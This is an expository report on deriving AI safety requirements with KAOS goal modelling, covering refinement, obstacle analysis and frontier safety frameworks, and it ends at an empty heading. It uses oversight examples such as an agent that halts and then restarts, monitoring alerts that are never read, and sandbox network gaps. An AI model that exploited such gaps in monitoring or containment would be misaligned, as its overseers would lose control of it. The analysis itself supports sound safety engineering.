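# Deriving AI safety requirements by reasoning backward from unacceptable outcomes

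## Goals, requirements and assumptions

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out which effects people want a system to have on the world around it, and what each part of the system must do to produce them. Engineers usually start from an outcome they want, but they can also start from one they fear and work backward to what particular people, devices and programs must do. The best developed method of this kind is KAOS, which Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues have built up since about 1990 on cases such as ambulance dispatch and train control. Can engineers use it to turn a feared effect of an advanced AI system, step by step, into testable requirements?

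The question matters most to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose models. In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish safety frameworks that describe how they handle severe risks. California has since required frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish such a framework. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, transparency is meant to make the developers of the most powerful models safe and accountable.

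### What a machine can and cannot guarantee

In the 1990s Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories gave the subject its central relation:

D, S ⊨ R

D is a set of statements about the domain, the part of the world where the machine will work. S is the specification, which states how the machine must behave at its inputs and outputs. R is the set of requirements, the things people want to be true in the world. D, S ⊨ R means that D and S entail R, so R is true in every possible course of events where D and S are true. Looking back on the 1997 paper in which she and Michael Jackson set this out, Zave writes that requirements concern only the environment.

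Software touches nothing but its own inputs and outputs, while its customers care about events further off. D has to bridge the gap. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, insists that the relation is an entailment and not an ordinary "if D and S, then R". An "if … then" would be one more claim about the world, which someone would have to go and check. With an entailment, R follows from D and S by reasoning alone, so every belief about the surroundings that the argument needs must appear in D, where people can attack it. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds a condition that is easy to forget: the statements on the left must be consistent with each other. (Contradictory premises entail anything at all.)

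His example is an automatic handbrake. The brake should release when the driver wants to pull away. A controller cannot sense what the driver wants, so the engineers have it release the brake when the engine-speed signal goes up. This rule entails the requirement if the signal goes up exactly when the engine speeds up, the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and she presses the accelerator exactly when she wants to pull away. The second assumption fails on a hot day, when the air conditioning comes on and speeds up the engine, releasing the brake on a parked car.

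The controller met its specification and the proof was valid, but a statement in D was false. Testing the software against S could not have revealed this. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the same kind of error may have caused a serious incident at Warsaw airport, when an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The braking logic relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the plane is aquaplaning.

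Machine learning makes D harder to write down. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trained model's behaviour depends on unstated assumptions about what the training data covered and where the system would run. The researchers simulated a car with a trained pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller, and used a search program to vary the pedestrian's size and clothing, the direction of crossing and the weather. The cases where the car failed to brake properly included small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. After such a failure, engineers can change the system, restate the requirement, or narrow D, for instance by declaring extreme fog to be outside the intended conditions of use. Narrowing D is easy, but it is justified only if someone then keeps the car out of extreme fog.

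*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) goes further and gives up the one-off proof for AI agents built on large language models, on the grounds that their actions are partly random and their surroundings keep changing. It instead proposes a loop in which the agent acts, checks the result and refines what it knows, coming closer to satisfying the requirement over time. This seems fine for booking a trip, but it is a poor fit for preventing a feared outcome, because the agent may discover that a belief is false only when the first catastrophe occurs. Where an outcome must not happen even once, the older relation is still the better standard, even when nobody can complete the proof.

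### Who answers for what

Authors use "requirement" in two senses. For Zave and Jackson, a requirement is any condition on the world that the machine should help bring about. KAOS calls this a *goal*, meaning a statement of what the whole system, people and machines together, should achieve, maintain or avoid. KAOS gives "requirement" a narrower meaning, which this report uses from here on.

In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier use "agent" for any human, device or program that can take on a goal. Most readers now take "agent" to mean an AI system that acts, so this report uses *responsible party* for the broader sense and "AI agent" for the current one. Few interesting goals can be assigned to one responsible party alone, so engineers break a goal into subgoals until a single party can take on each one. These final subgoals are called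 *leaf goals*. A leaf goal is a *requirement* if the responsible party is part of the system under construction, and an *assumption* if the party belongs to the environment. For example, "The driver presses the accelerator if she wants to start" is an assumption about the driver.

Builders can enforce requirements but generally not assumptions. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde acknowledges that they rely on regulations and organisational norms, and hope that the assumptions hold.

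A *domain property* is different again, since it is not a goal. It is a statement about the environment that holds whatever the system does, such as a physical law, or the fact that a car's engine speeds up when the air conditioning starts. People can negotiate a goal, weaken it or trade it against another goal. They can't negotiate with an engine. The set of all domain properties has the short name Dom, and with it the relation becomes:

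Dom, assumptions, requirements ⊨ goal

Assumptions and domain properties are both premises in the proof. A person or device can violate an assumption at any time, whereas a domain property can be wrong only if the engineers made a mistake in stating it.

Suppose that an AI developer's safety argument depends on staff reading the alerts from a monitoring program. "A member of staff reads each alert within ten minutes" is an assumption, because the staff are not part of the software. The developer can write procedures and train people to follow them, as van Lamsweerde recommends for assumptions about people, but software tests cannot check whether they do. If the developer instead has a program suspend the AI agent at every alert, responding to alerts becomes a testable requirement. The trained model is harder to classify. A leaf goal assigned to the model counts as a requirement because the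 developer builds the model, but the developer cannot enforce that goal the way a programmer can enforce a rule in code.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three rules for telling whether a machine could carry out a "shall" statement. The statement may mention only events and states that the machine shares with its environment, it may constrain only what the machine directly controls, and its conditions may depend only on what has already happened. "Release the brake when the driver wants to start" breaks the first rule because the controller can't detect what the driver wants. "The model shall refuse anyone who intends harm" breaks it too, because the model receives a person's text, not their intention. It is still a good goal, but someone has to choose an observable sign to stand in for intention, and each such sign adds an assumption to the argument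 that may be false.

### Writing a goal in temporal logic

Most KAOS goals stay in prose, but engineers write especially important ones in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A formula is true or false of a history, which is a sequence of states of the whole system. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* uses about a dozen operators, but four are enough for what follows.

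| Written | Read as | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| □ P | always P | P holds now and in every later state |
| ◊ P | eventually P | P holds now or in some later state |
| ◊≤d P | P within d | P holds at some moment no more than d from now |
| P W N | P unless N | P holds until N does, or for ever if N never does |

A double arrow, P ⇒ Q, abbreviates □ (P → Q): at every moment, if P holds then Q holds. The top goal of van Lamsweerde's ambulance service then reads

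IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14 min AmbulanceOnScene

or in words, whenever someone reports an incident, an ambulance is on the scene within 14 minutes. The deadline matters more than it may seem. Without it, an ambulance that has not come may always still come, and no record of finite length could ever show that the service had failed.

Goals in KAOS fall into four patterns, based on the behaviour over time that they require. The formulas below come from van Lamsweerde and Letier. C is the current condition that triggers the goal, T is the target condition, and N is a new condition that ends the obligation. The examples are for an AI agent that a developer is testing.

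| Pattern | Formula | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◊ T | Whenever C holds, T comes true sooner or later | After an alert, a person reads it |
| Cease | C ⇒ ◊ ¬T | Whenever C holds, T stops being true sooner or later | After a halt order, the AI agent stops running |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | Whenever C holds, T holds; or T holds from then on unless N | While the AI agent runs, the log is recording |
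| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | Whenever C holds, T does not; or T stays false from then on unless N | During a test, the AI agent changes nothing outside the test environment |

In practice engineers put a deadline on the ◊ in the first two rows. Achieve and Cease goals make a system do something, while Maintain and Avoid goals restrict what it may do, and it is easy to pick the wrong kind. A Cease goal, for instance, asks only that T be false at some moment. An AI agent that halts on command and starts again a second later has complied. Whoever wants it to stay off needs an Avoid goal as well:

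HaltConfirmed ⇒ ¬AgentRunning W RestartApproved

KAOS also has *soft goals*, such as "the assistant should be pleasant to use", which no history satisfies or violates outright. Engineers use them to compare designs. They can't be used to rule out an unacceptable outcome, because a design can do better than the alternatives and still allow it.

### From an unacceptable outcome to an Avoid goal

An *unacceptable outcome* is a state of the world that the people responsible have decided must not come about, and they state it before anyone chooses a design. Call it U. What they fear is that U will hold at some time or other, which is ◊ U. To rule it out they negate the formula, and "not eventually" is the same as "always not":

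¬ ◊ U is equivalent to □ ¬U

The right-hand side is the simplest form of an Avoid goal, which KAOS users write as Avoid [U]. Van Lamsweerde recommends an informal version of the same step for any project: listing the problems with the present system, negating each one, and using the results as a first list of goals.

Take as U "an AI agent under test changes a computer system outside the test environment". The goal is then Avoid [OutsideChangeDuringTest], or with the condition spelled out:

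TestRunning ⇒ ¬OutsideChange

So the first step of the derivation is mechanical, and the only difficulty is defining U. Jackson advises engineers to build their descriptions only from terms whose instances people can recognise reliably, and warns that everyday nouns often fail this test. Even "flight" causes problems in an airline's software, because it isn't clear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. "Loss of control" is surely worse. A team that writes Avoid [LossOfControl] has a well-formed formula but not yet a usable goal, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether control had been lost. "OutsideChange" is better but still needs work. For example, when an AI agent only reads a web page, the visit adds a line to the server's log, and the definition needs to settle whether that counts as a change.

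Engineers could also satisfy an Avoid goal on its own by never switching the system on. They therefore need at least one Achieve goal as well, for example that each test ends with a usable result, and the requirements they derive have to satisfy both. Van Lamsweerde describes two checks on requirements from earlier work by K. Yue. A specification is complete with respect to a set of goals if engineers can prove every goal from the specification and the known properties of the domain. A requirement is pertinent if the proof of at least one goal uses it. It is also useful to check whether a company's existing safety measures are pertinent. If no proof of any Avoid goal uses a given measure, either the proofs are missing something or the measure is there for some other reason.

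As it stands, Avoid [OutsideChangeDuringTest] doesn't make any specific party responsible. The AI agent, the software that confines it, the network and the staff who set up the test all affect whether this goal is met, and none of them could guarantee it alone.

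## Refining a goal until someone can be held to it

When no single party can guarantee a goal, KAOS users ask HOW the system could achieve it, and the answers become subgoals. They also ask WHY about goals and rules that people already take for granted, which leads up to a parent goal, because there may be another way to achieve it. If a railway engineer says that two trains must never be on the same block of track, the answer to WHY is that they might collide. Van Lamsweerde's alternative is to always keep each train far enough behind the one ahead to stop in the worst case.

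A set of subgoals that together suffice for the parent is an *AND-refinement*. If there are several such sets, as with the trains, they form an *OR-refinement*, and the engineers need only one of them. Refining the subgoals in turn produces a graph with the broadest goals at the top and the leaf goals at the bottom.

### What each refinement has to prove

Every AND-refinement creates something to prove. Van Lamsweerde gives three conditions on the subgoals SG1, …, SGn of a goal G.

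| Condition | Formula | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | SG1, …, SGn, Dom ⊨ G | Everyone does their part and G can still fail |
| Consistent | SG1, …, SGn, Dom ⊭ false | The parties cannot all do their parts |
| Minimal | Dom and the subgoals, leaving out any one of them, ⊭ G | Someone has to meet a subgoal that G does not need |

Completeness matters most for safety and is easy to get wrong. Suppose that a train on one block should eventually reach the next. Van Lamsweerde shows that this goal needs three subgoals: the signal eventually changes to "go", a train on the block moves on once it has a "go" signal, and the train waits on its block until then. The first two are obvious, but they aren't enough without the third, because the train could leave its block before the signal changes.

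Minimality is an awkward fit for safety engineering. Suppose that a sandbox (software that confines an AI agent) and a block on network traffic would each be enough to prevent outside changes during a test. The proof then needs only one of them, and a strict reading of minimality would have the engineers drop the other. Most would want to keep both, because either might fail. The proof doesn't account for this because at this stage it assumes that every party does its part. The engineers consider failures only later, when they start looking for obstacles.

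Engineers can check a refinement with a theorem prover, but this takes an expert, and a failed proof gives little clue to what is wrong. They can also have a solver search for a history in which the subgoals hold but the parent goal fails. Such a history may point to the missing subgoal. If the solver finds none, the parent goal could still fail in a history longer than the search allowed.

The easiest way is to reuse a refinement that someone has already proved. KAOS has a catalogue of these *refinement patterns*, and the one that engineers need most often is the milestone pattern. It splits an Achieve goal at some intermediate condition M:

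C ⇒ ◊ T is refined into C ⇒ ◊ M and M ⇒ ◊ T

If condition C always leads eventually to milestone M, and M always leads eventually to target T, then C always leads eventually to T. If the subgoals have deadlines, the deadline for reaching T from C is their sum. The logic is trivial, but choosing M takes skill. Even so, van Lamsweerde reports in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2004) that refinement patterns were very helpful for finding missing goals in industrial projects, most of which did no formal analysis.

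### When one party can take the goal on

Refinement stops when a single party can observe and control everything the subgoal mentions. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde make this condition precise by listing the variables each party monitors and those it controls, and by identifying five reasons why a party may be unable to take on a goal.

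| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The party cannot observe something in the goal | Dispatch software has no way to observe where an accident is | Let it use a record of the location, and make someone responsible for the record's accuracy |
| The party cannot control something in the goal | Dispatch software cannot drive an ambulance | Choose a milestone that it does control, such as issuing an order |
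| The goal depends on the future | A railway gate should be open whenever no train will cross in the next few minutes | Anticipate the event from something observable now, or weaken the goal |
| Circumstances can make the goal impossible | No ambulance nearby is free | Prevent those circumstances, or make an exception for them |
| The goal has no deadline | The crew replies "eventually" | Add a deadline |

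The top three rows correspond to Jackson and Zave's rules for "shall" statements. Letier and van Lamsweerde also proved that the list of five is complete, meaning that if a goal has none of these problems, the party has some way to meet it.

Letier and van Lamsweerde's definition also says that a party can take on a goal only if it can meet the goal without restricting its behaviour more than the goal does. Suppose that a mine's pump must be on whenever the water is high, and that the controller can switch the pump but has no water sensor. The controller could meet the goal by leaving the pump on for ever, but the definition rules this out because the goal allows the pump to be off when the water is not high. Similarly, a language model that cannot tell who intends harm could satisfy "refuse anyone who intends harm" by refusing everyone.

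### Sending an ambulance

The goal of getting an ambulance to the scene within 14 minutes is a good test of all this. Van Lamsweerde and Letier modelled it on the London Ambulance Service, whose dispatch system failed twice in late 1992. With "ambulance mobilised" as the milestone, the goal splits in two. Within 3 minutes of the call, the service mobilises an ambulance that can arrive within 11 minutes. An ambulance mobilised in this way then arrives within 11 minutes, which is up to its crew. The 3-minute goal reads as follows, for every call cl and incident inc:

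Responded(cl) ∧ About(cl, inc) ⇒ ◊≤3 min ∃ a: Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ •[Available(a) ∧ TimeDist(a.Loc, inc.Loc) ≤ 11 min]

Here ∃ a means "there is an ambulance a such that", and • means "in the previous state". The formula means that once someone has answered a call about an incident, the service mobilises an ambulance within three minutes, and that this ambulance was available and at most 11 minutes away just before it was mobilised. An ambulance counts as mobilised if it has a crew and its destination is the scene of the incident.

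Van Lamsweerde and Letier refine this goal into three subgoals: someone files the incident, the service allocates an ambulance to it, and the allocated ambulance is mobilised. Letier and van Lamsweerde show that the dispatch software can't take on the whole goal. It cannot observe where the incident and the ambulances really are or which ambulances are free, and it cannot control whether an ambulance is mobilised. Also, nobody could achieve the goal when there is no free ambulance near the scene.

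They repair these problems one at a time. An incident form stands in for the incident, and a set of records stands in for the ambulances. An allocation order is the milestone between the form and the mobilised ambulance. A new goal makes sure that there is always an ambulance near enough, and the software's own goal gets an exception in case there isn't. The deadlines f, g and h are left open:

| Subgoal | Responsible party | Kind |
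|---|---|---|
| Each urgent call leads to an incident form within f | Control assistant, who takes the call | Assumption |
| The form gives the right location and time of call | Control assistant | Assumption |
| Every location always has a free ambulance within 11 minutes | Nobody yet: it depends on how many crews are on duty and where they wait | Needs refining |
| The records of where ambulances are and which are free are accurate | Some combination of crews, radio operator, terminals in the ambulances, tracking system and dispatch software | Needs refining |
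| Within g of a form, there is an order for an ambulance that is free and within 11 minutes according to the records, if there is one | Dispatch software | Requirement |
| Within h of an order, the allocated ambulance is mobilised, with the scene of the incident as its destination | Ambulance crew | Assumption |

The dispatch software alone is responsible for one of the six rows. The crew's row is simplified, because the order has to reach the crew first. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's more detailed model, the order goes from the software through the communication network to a printer at the station or a terminal in the ambulance. They list eight leaf goals for this route, and the software is responsible for two.

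The table does not yet entail the 3-minute goal. The sum of f, g and h must also be no more than three minutes. There is another gap, similar to the one with the waiting train, because an ambulance that is ten minutes away when the software chooses it may be fifteen minutes away or busy with another patient by the time the crew reads the order. Engineers need a further subgoal that the ambulance stays free and close enough until then. Letier and van Lamsweerde acknowledge that they left out some subgoals and domain properties to keep the example short.

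### From a leaf goal to operations

The last step turns each of the software's leaf goals into conditions on its operations, so that a programmer knows what the software should do and when. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, separate conditions that describe an operation from conditions that engineers impose on it to meet a goal. A *domain precondition* and a *domain postcondition* describe the states before and after the operation. Engineers can impose a *required precondition*, which permits the software to perform the operation only if the condition holds. They can also impose a *trigger condition*, which obliges the software to perform the operation when the condition becomes true, provided that the domain precondition holds.

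In their earlier paper, van Lamsweerde and Letier derive these conditions for an operation called Mobilize, supposing that the software is responsible for the whole 3-minute goal. The required precondition is that the ambulance is free and within 11 minutes. The trigger is that three minutes have passed since someone answered the call. If no ambulance is near enough when the time is up, the software must mobilise one and may not. KAOS has a consistency rule to catch this:

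trigger ∧ domain precondition ⇒ required precondition

The clash has the same cause as one of the reasons why the software couldn't take on the goal: sometimes there is no ambulance to send. With the leaf goal that the software *can* take on, the conflict goes away. The operation is now "issue an allocation order", and its conditions become:

| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| Domain precondition | There is no order for this incident form |
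| Domain postcondition | There is an order for this form, naming ambulance a |
| Required precondition | According to the records, a is free and within 11 minutes |
| Trigger | The deadline g is up and, according to the records, at least one such ambulance exists |

Testers can check all of this directly. They give the program forms and ambulance records, and look at which orders it issues and when.

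A trigger on one operation is often not enough. The mine pump needs a trigger that requires switching it on when the high-water signal is on, and a required precondition that forbids switching it off until the signal is off. Likewise, if the dispatch software can cancel orders, cancelling needs its own conditions.

The difference between "may" and "must" is useful for AI agents too. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) sort an AI agent's actions into those it may take freely, those that need a person's approval and those it may never take. In their hospital example, the agent may read a patient's chart, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to review, and may never sign a discharge order. They argue that goal models such as KAOS lack constructs for tiered permissions and approvals. This seems too harsh, since "a clinician has approved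 this action" can be written as a required precondition. Their argument is stronger for handoffs and for limits on what an agent may remember, since KAOS has no ready-made notation for either.

### Trying it on a catastrophe

Now let the unacceptable outcome be "an AI system causes a catastrophe". Negating it is as mechanical as before, and gives Avoid [AICatastrophe].

The next step is to define the terms, which is where the derivation first stalls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which describes a catastrophic outcome as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". That wording is as open to dispute as "loss of control", but a lawmaker or a company can fix it by picking a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The ambulance engineers took their 3 and 11 minutes from a published standard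 called ORCON. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the lack of established standards and regulations is a large part of why safety requirements for frontier AI are so hard to derive.

"Causes" is harder to define. If attackers got some of their plan from a model and the rest from textbooks, it is unclear whether the model caused the attack. In its framework, the same developer considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Applying this requires knowing what the attackers could have done without the model.

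Suppose that the definitions are settled. The developer's answer to HOW is to map the causal pathways that could lead to each catastrophic outcome, and to describe threat scenarios that might be sufficient to bring it about. This is backward reasoning of the right kind, but AND-refinement needs something stronger. To get from Avoid [Pathway1], …, Avoid [Pathwayn] to Avoid [AICatastrophe], engineers need a domain property:

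AICatastrophe ⇒ Pathway1 ∨ … ∨ Pathwayn

The scenarios must cover every way a catastrophe could come about. Showing that each scenario is sufficient for a catastrophe doesn't establish this, however many scenarios there are. Railway engineers can rely on the fact that two trains must be in the same place to collide. Nobody knows of a comparable fact that covers every way an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

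Refinement works better within a single pathway. An attacker can't release a pathogen without first acquiring it, so achieving Avoid [PathogenAcquired] is enough to block that pathway. This is the milestone pattern in reverse, since preventing a necessary milestone prevents every later step in the pathway.

Then someone has to take on the subgoals. "No AI system" covers the systems of every developer in the world, and no developer controls the others' models. A developer also loses control of its own models once it publishes their weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and it doesn't control who can buy laboratory supplies. It can take on goals about the models it runs itself, but the rest of the proof depends on other companies and governments, whose leaf goals the developer has to treat as assumptions.

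Even the developer's share is awkward to assign if the responsible party is a trained model. KAOS treats observation and control as all or nothing, so a pump controller either has a water sensor or it doesn't. A trained detector may observe something only in some circumstances. Bennaceur and colleagues, for example, derive safe crossing for pedestrians from a system that consistently detects the crossing and brakes, provided that the crossing is visible. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research which found that, for systems with machine learning, KAOS does not cover monitoring that works only under certain conditions or responsibility that a party meets only with some probability. Van Lamsweerde had already complained in 2004 that there was no simple and precise way to reason about goals that a system satisfies in only X% of cases, and he and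 his colleagues later added probabilities to the method.

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) raises the more basic objection that KAOS assumes rational agents whose reasoning engineers have written by hand, whereas a language model is partly random and its behaviour depends on prompts. This overlooks the people in KAOS models, such as ambulance crews. Nobody wrote their reasoning, but engineers still assign leaf goals to them, as assumptions that may turn out false. A trained model may likewise not adopt the goal its developer assigns. It is safer to treat that goal as an assumption too, and to assign whatever the developer must be able to enforce to ordinary software around the model.

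## Obstacles and how they are derived

A complete refinement shows that the top goal holds as long as every party meets its leaf goals, but eventually one of them won't. Crews get lost, drivers miss signals and staff leave alerts unread. Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first versions of goals tend to be too ideal, and they want engineers to look for such failures early enough to change the goals or assign them to someone else. By the time programmers write code to handle exceptions, others have already decided what the software and the people will each do.

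### Obstruction and possibility

An *obstacle* to a goal G is a condition O that meets both of these conditions:

| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G | If O occurs, G fails |
| Possibility | {O, Dom} ⊭ false | Nothing known about the domain rules O out |

G can be any goal, including a requirement on the software or an assumption about a person. KAOS goals are conditions that must hold at every moment, so an obstacle only has to occur once to obstruct one. The obstacle's formula therefore starts with ◊.

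Possibility looks like a formality, but without it the definition would let in nonsense, because contradictory premises entail anything. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's example is a device that must raise an alarm when its pressure drops:

Running ∧ PressureTooLow ⇒ AlarmRaised

Suppose that an engineer proposes the following obstacle. The alarm stays silent if the pressure is too low during startup, and at some moment the device is running and starting up with the pressure too low. This would certainly violate the goal. But the device can't be in both modes at once:

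Running ⇒ ¬Startup

The situation therefore cannot arise, and the engineers can cross it off.

If the device is briefly in both modes while it switches, the assumption that it is only ever in one rules out a real obstacle. This is a good reason to be strict about what goes into Dom, the set of domain properties. If a team testing an AI agent records "the test environment has no route to the internet" as a domain property, every obstacle that involves the internet comes out as impossible. The statement is really a leaf goal for whoever configures the network, and it has obstacles of its own, such as a forgotten proxy server.

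To show that an obstacle is possible, engineers need only describe one course of events that is consistent with Dom and in which the obstacle occurs. The obstacle may still be very unlikely. Engineers estimate its likelihood and severity afterwards, and may decide to accept it.

### From scenarios to a formal definition

Colin Potts of the Georgia Institute of Technology introduced obstacles in 1995 as the counterpart of goals. Potts looked for them informally, by writing scenarios of how people and software would interact. In a later project report, *Improving Requirements Completeness through Inquiry-Based Goal Refinement* (1999), Potts acknowledged that there is no objective way to measure what share of possible uses the scenarios cover. Potts also wanted engineers to study real workplaces, partly because some obstacles come from people bending the rules in ways that make their work more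 flexible.

*Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 1998) gave the precise definition of an obstacle and formal techniques for deriving obstacles. Their longer paper of 2000 extended the techniques and defined what it means for a set of obstacles to be complete. Van Lamsweerde and Letier used these techniques to derive all 17 obstacles that Potts had found for a meeting scheduler, and about a dozen more. The additional obstacles are the more impressive result, because van Lamsweerde and Letier already knew Potts's list and could aim for the 17.

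### Hazards, threats, faults and conflicts

Several terms from other fields name obstacles to a particular kind of goal. A *hazard* obstructs a safety goal, and a *threat* obstructs a security goal. A *fault* may keep a program from meeting its specification, so engineers need a specification to look for faults. The automatic handbrake had no fault in this sense, but the air conditioning was an obstacle to one of the assumptions about the engine.

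A conflict involves at least two goals. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, use the mine pump again. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine. Both goals can hold for years, until high water and methane occur together:

◊ (HighWater ∧ Methane)

A *boundary condition* is a condition under which, given Dom, two goals cannot both hold, although either could hold without the other. Van Lamsweerde and Letier treat an obstacle as the special case with only one goal.

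Obstacles and conflicts between goals need different fixes. A broken pump is an obstacle to pumping out high water, and a more reliable pump would help. A more reliable pump would not resolve the conflict over methane, because someone has to decide which goal takes priority. An AI developer would face such a conflict if a test could produce a usable result only if the AI agent changed something outside the test environment.

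### Regression

The most systematic way to find obstacles is to negate the goal and then make the negation more specific. Logic alone is sometimes enough for the first step. The negation of "the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator" splits into two cases: the engine speeds up when the driver hasn't pressed the accelerator, or the driver presses it and the engine doesn't respond. Van Lamsweerde's obstacle tree for the handbrake puts the air conditioning under the first case.

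To go further, engineers need facts about the domain. Van Lamsweerde and Letier adapted a technique called *regression*, which researchers had already used in AI planning. For an Achieve goal C ⇒ ◊ T it goes like this:

1. Negate the goal, which gives ◊ (C ∧ □ ¬T). At some moment C holds, and from then on T never does.
2. Find a condition N that is necessary for T, so that T ⇒ N.
3. Replace ¬T with ¬N, which gives the candidate obstacle ◊ (C ∧ □ ¬N).
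4. Repeat with something that is necessary for N, or go back and try another necessary condition for T.

The replacement is valid because T can't hold without N. If N never holds, neither does T, so the new formula still entails that the goal fails. Regression doesn't guarantee that the situation the new formula describes can occur, so the engineers have to check that separately.

In the meeting scheduler, the goal is that people attend the meetings they should attend, if they know about them and the time and place suit them. Leaving out the variables for the person and the meeting, it reads:

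Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ⇒ ◊ Participates

Its negation is that someone meets all three conditions and never takes part:

◊ (Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ∧ □ ¬Participates)

What is necessary for taking part? The meeting has to be held, and it has to be convenient for the person at that point:

Participates ⇒ Holds ∧ Convenient

Anyone for whom one of these is always missing cannot take part, so the obstacle becomes:

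◊ (Intended ∧ Informed ∧ Convenient ∧ □ (¬Holds ∨ ¬Convenient))

This covers the case where the organisers keep postponing the meeting so that it never takes place, and the case where something comes up at the last minute and the date is no longer convenient. Both are easy to imagine, so both are possible. The engineers can then go back to Participates and try another necessary condition, that the participant has the right date in mind. Its negation is that the participant has the wrong date in mind, either because someone sent the wrong one or because the participant mixed up two dates.

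The goal contains nothing about what people believe, so someone had to think of the domain property about dates first. Regression can't produce an obstacle that depends on a fact missing from Dom. The same limit applies to the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving along the runway. Regression gives three obstacles to this assumption: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or the plane is aquaplaning. It gives the last one only if an engineer has already written down that the wheels don't turn during aquaplaning.

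Still, engineers can start with a sparse Dom and add to it by asking domain experts what must be true for T to happen, which is a much more focused question than "What could go wrong?" Suppose the goal is that a person reads each alert about an AI agent. Someone must be on duty, the alert must reach that person's screen, and the person must be able to distinguish it from everything else there. The negation of each condition is a candidate obstacle.

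Engineers also have to decide when to stop breaking an obstacle down into its causes. For the ambulance service's vehicle tracking system, van Lamsweerde and Letier stopped at "the recorded location is inaccurate", which just negates the goal. They didn't know enough about the tracking system to find the causes, but they could deal with wrong locations without knowing what caused them. Engineers are in much the same position with a trained model. Nobody can list the conditions necessary for a language model to refuse a harmful request, so the obstacle stays at "the model complies". That is specific enough if other software can limit the damage whatever the cause, but it is little help in repairing the model.

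Regression by hand takes a lot of work, and for years no software could do it. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, automated the search for obstacles in a different way. Their tool uses a model checker, a program that explores all the behaviour a model allows. The model checker produces one history from Dom that violates the goal and one that satisfies it. A learning program then generates conditions that hold in the violation but not in the success. An engineer selects the likely and severe ones, the tool adds their negations to its assumptions, and the search repeats until no violation is left.

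In the example, a train must stop when the signal is set to stop. According to Dom, the train stops only if the driver responds and the signal is visible. The model checker finds a history in which the signal changes to stop, the driver ignores it and the train keeps going. One obstacle is therefore that the driver does not respond, and another is that something, such as fog, hides the signal. Every obstacle found this way is consistent with Dom, because it comes from a history that Dom allows. People still have to supply the facts about drivers and signals.

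### Proved patterns

As with refinement, engineers can reuse a pattern instead of doing the derivation themselves. Van Lamsweerde and Letier compiled a catalogue of obstruction patterns and proved each one correct with a verification tool. The formulas need one more operator, U, where P U N means that N eventually holds and P holds until then.

| Pattern | Goal | Fact about the domain | Obstacle |
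|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | C ⇒ ◊ T | T cannot happen before M | ◊ (C ∧ □ ¬M) |
| Starvation | C ⇒ ◊ T | T ⇒ P | ◊ (C ∧ □ (¬T U ¬P)) |
| Non-persistence | C ⇒ ◊ T | P must last from C until T | ◊ (C ∧ (¬T U ¬P)) |
| Backward chain | C ⇒ □ T | B ⇒ ◊ ¬T | ◊ (C ∧ ◊ B) |

The milestone pattern is the easiest to apply. Participants must receive the scheduler's request before they can tell it when they are free. If they never do, either the request didn't arrive or it arrived and they didn't answer. The engineers can then look for the causes of each failure separately.

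Starvation is easier to overlook because nobody has to do anything wrong. A library user requests a book, but each time a copy comes back, someone else borrows it first. The library follows its rules, yet the request is never met. The same could happen to an alert about an AI agent. If staff always read the most urgent alert first, T is "a person reads this alert" and P is "no more urgent alert is waiting". If more urgent alerts keep arriving before staff reach this one, nobody ever reads it.

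The backward chain is used for goals that require a condition to keep holding. Suppose a log should record everything from the start of a test onward. A full disk eventually stops the log, so a disk that fills up after the test starts is an obstacle. Engineers can repeat the step by asking what fills the disk.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply non-persistence to the ambulance crew, who have 11 minutes to reach the scene. They find two conditions that must hold for the whole journey. The ambulance must stay mobilised for this incident, and the remaining travel time must keep falling. The corresponding obstacles are that someone retracts the mobilisation, and that the ambulance stops or goes in the wrong direction. They refine these into breakdowns, heavy traffic, and crews who get lost in an unfamiliar part of the city.

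These are sensible concerns, but the claim about travel time is false as stated. An ambulance that is five minutes away can wait at a junction for one minute and still arrive in time, so a stop does not necessarily make the goal fail. The proof of a pattern guarantees only that the obstacle follows from the domain property. If the property is too strong, as here, the engineers may waste effort on a harmless stop. A missing property is worse, because they may never think of the obstacle.

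### Rules of thumb

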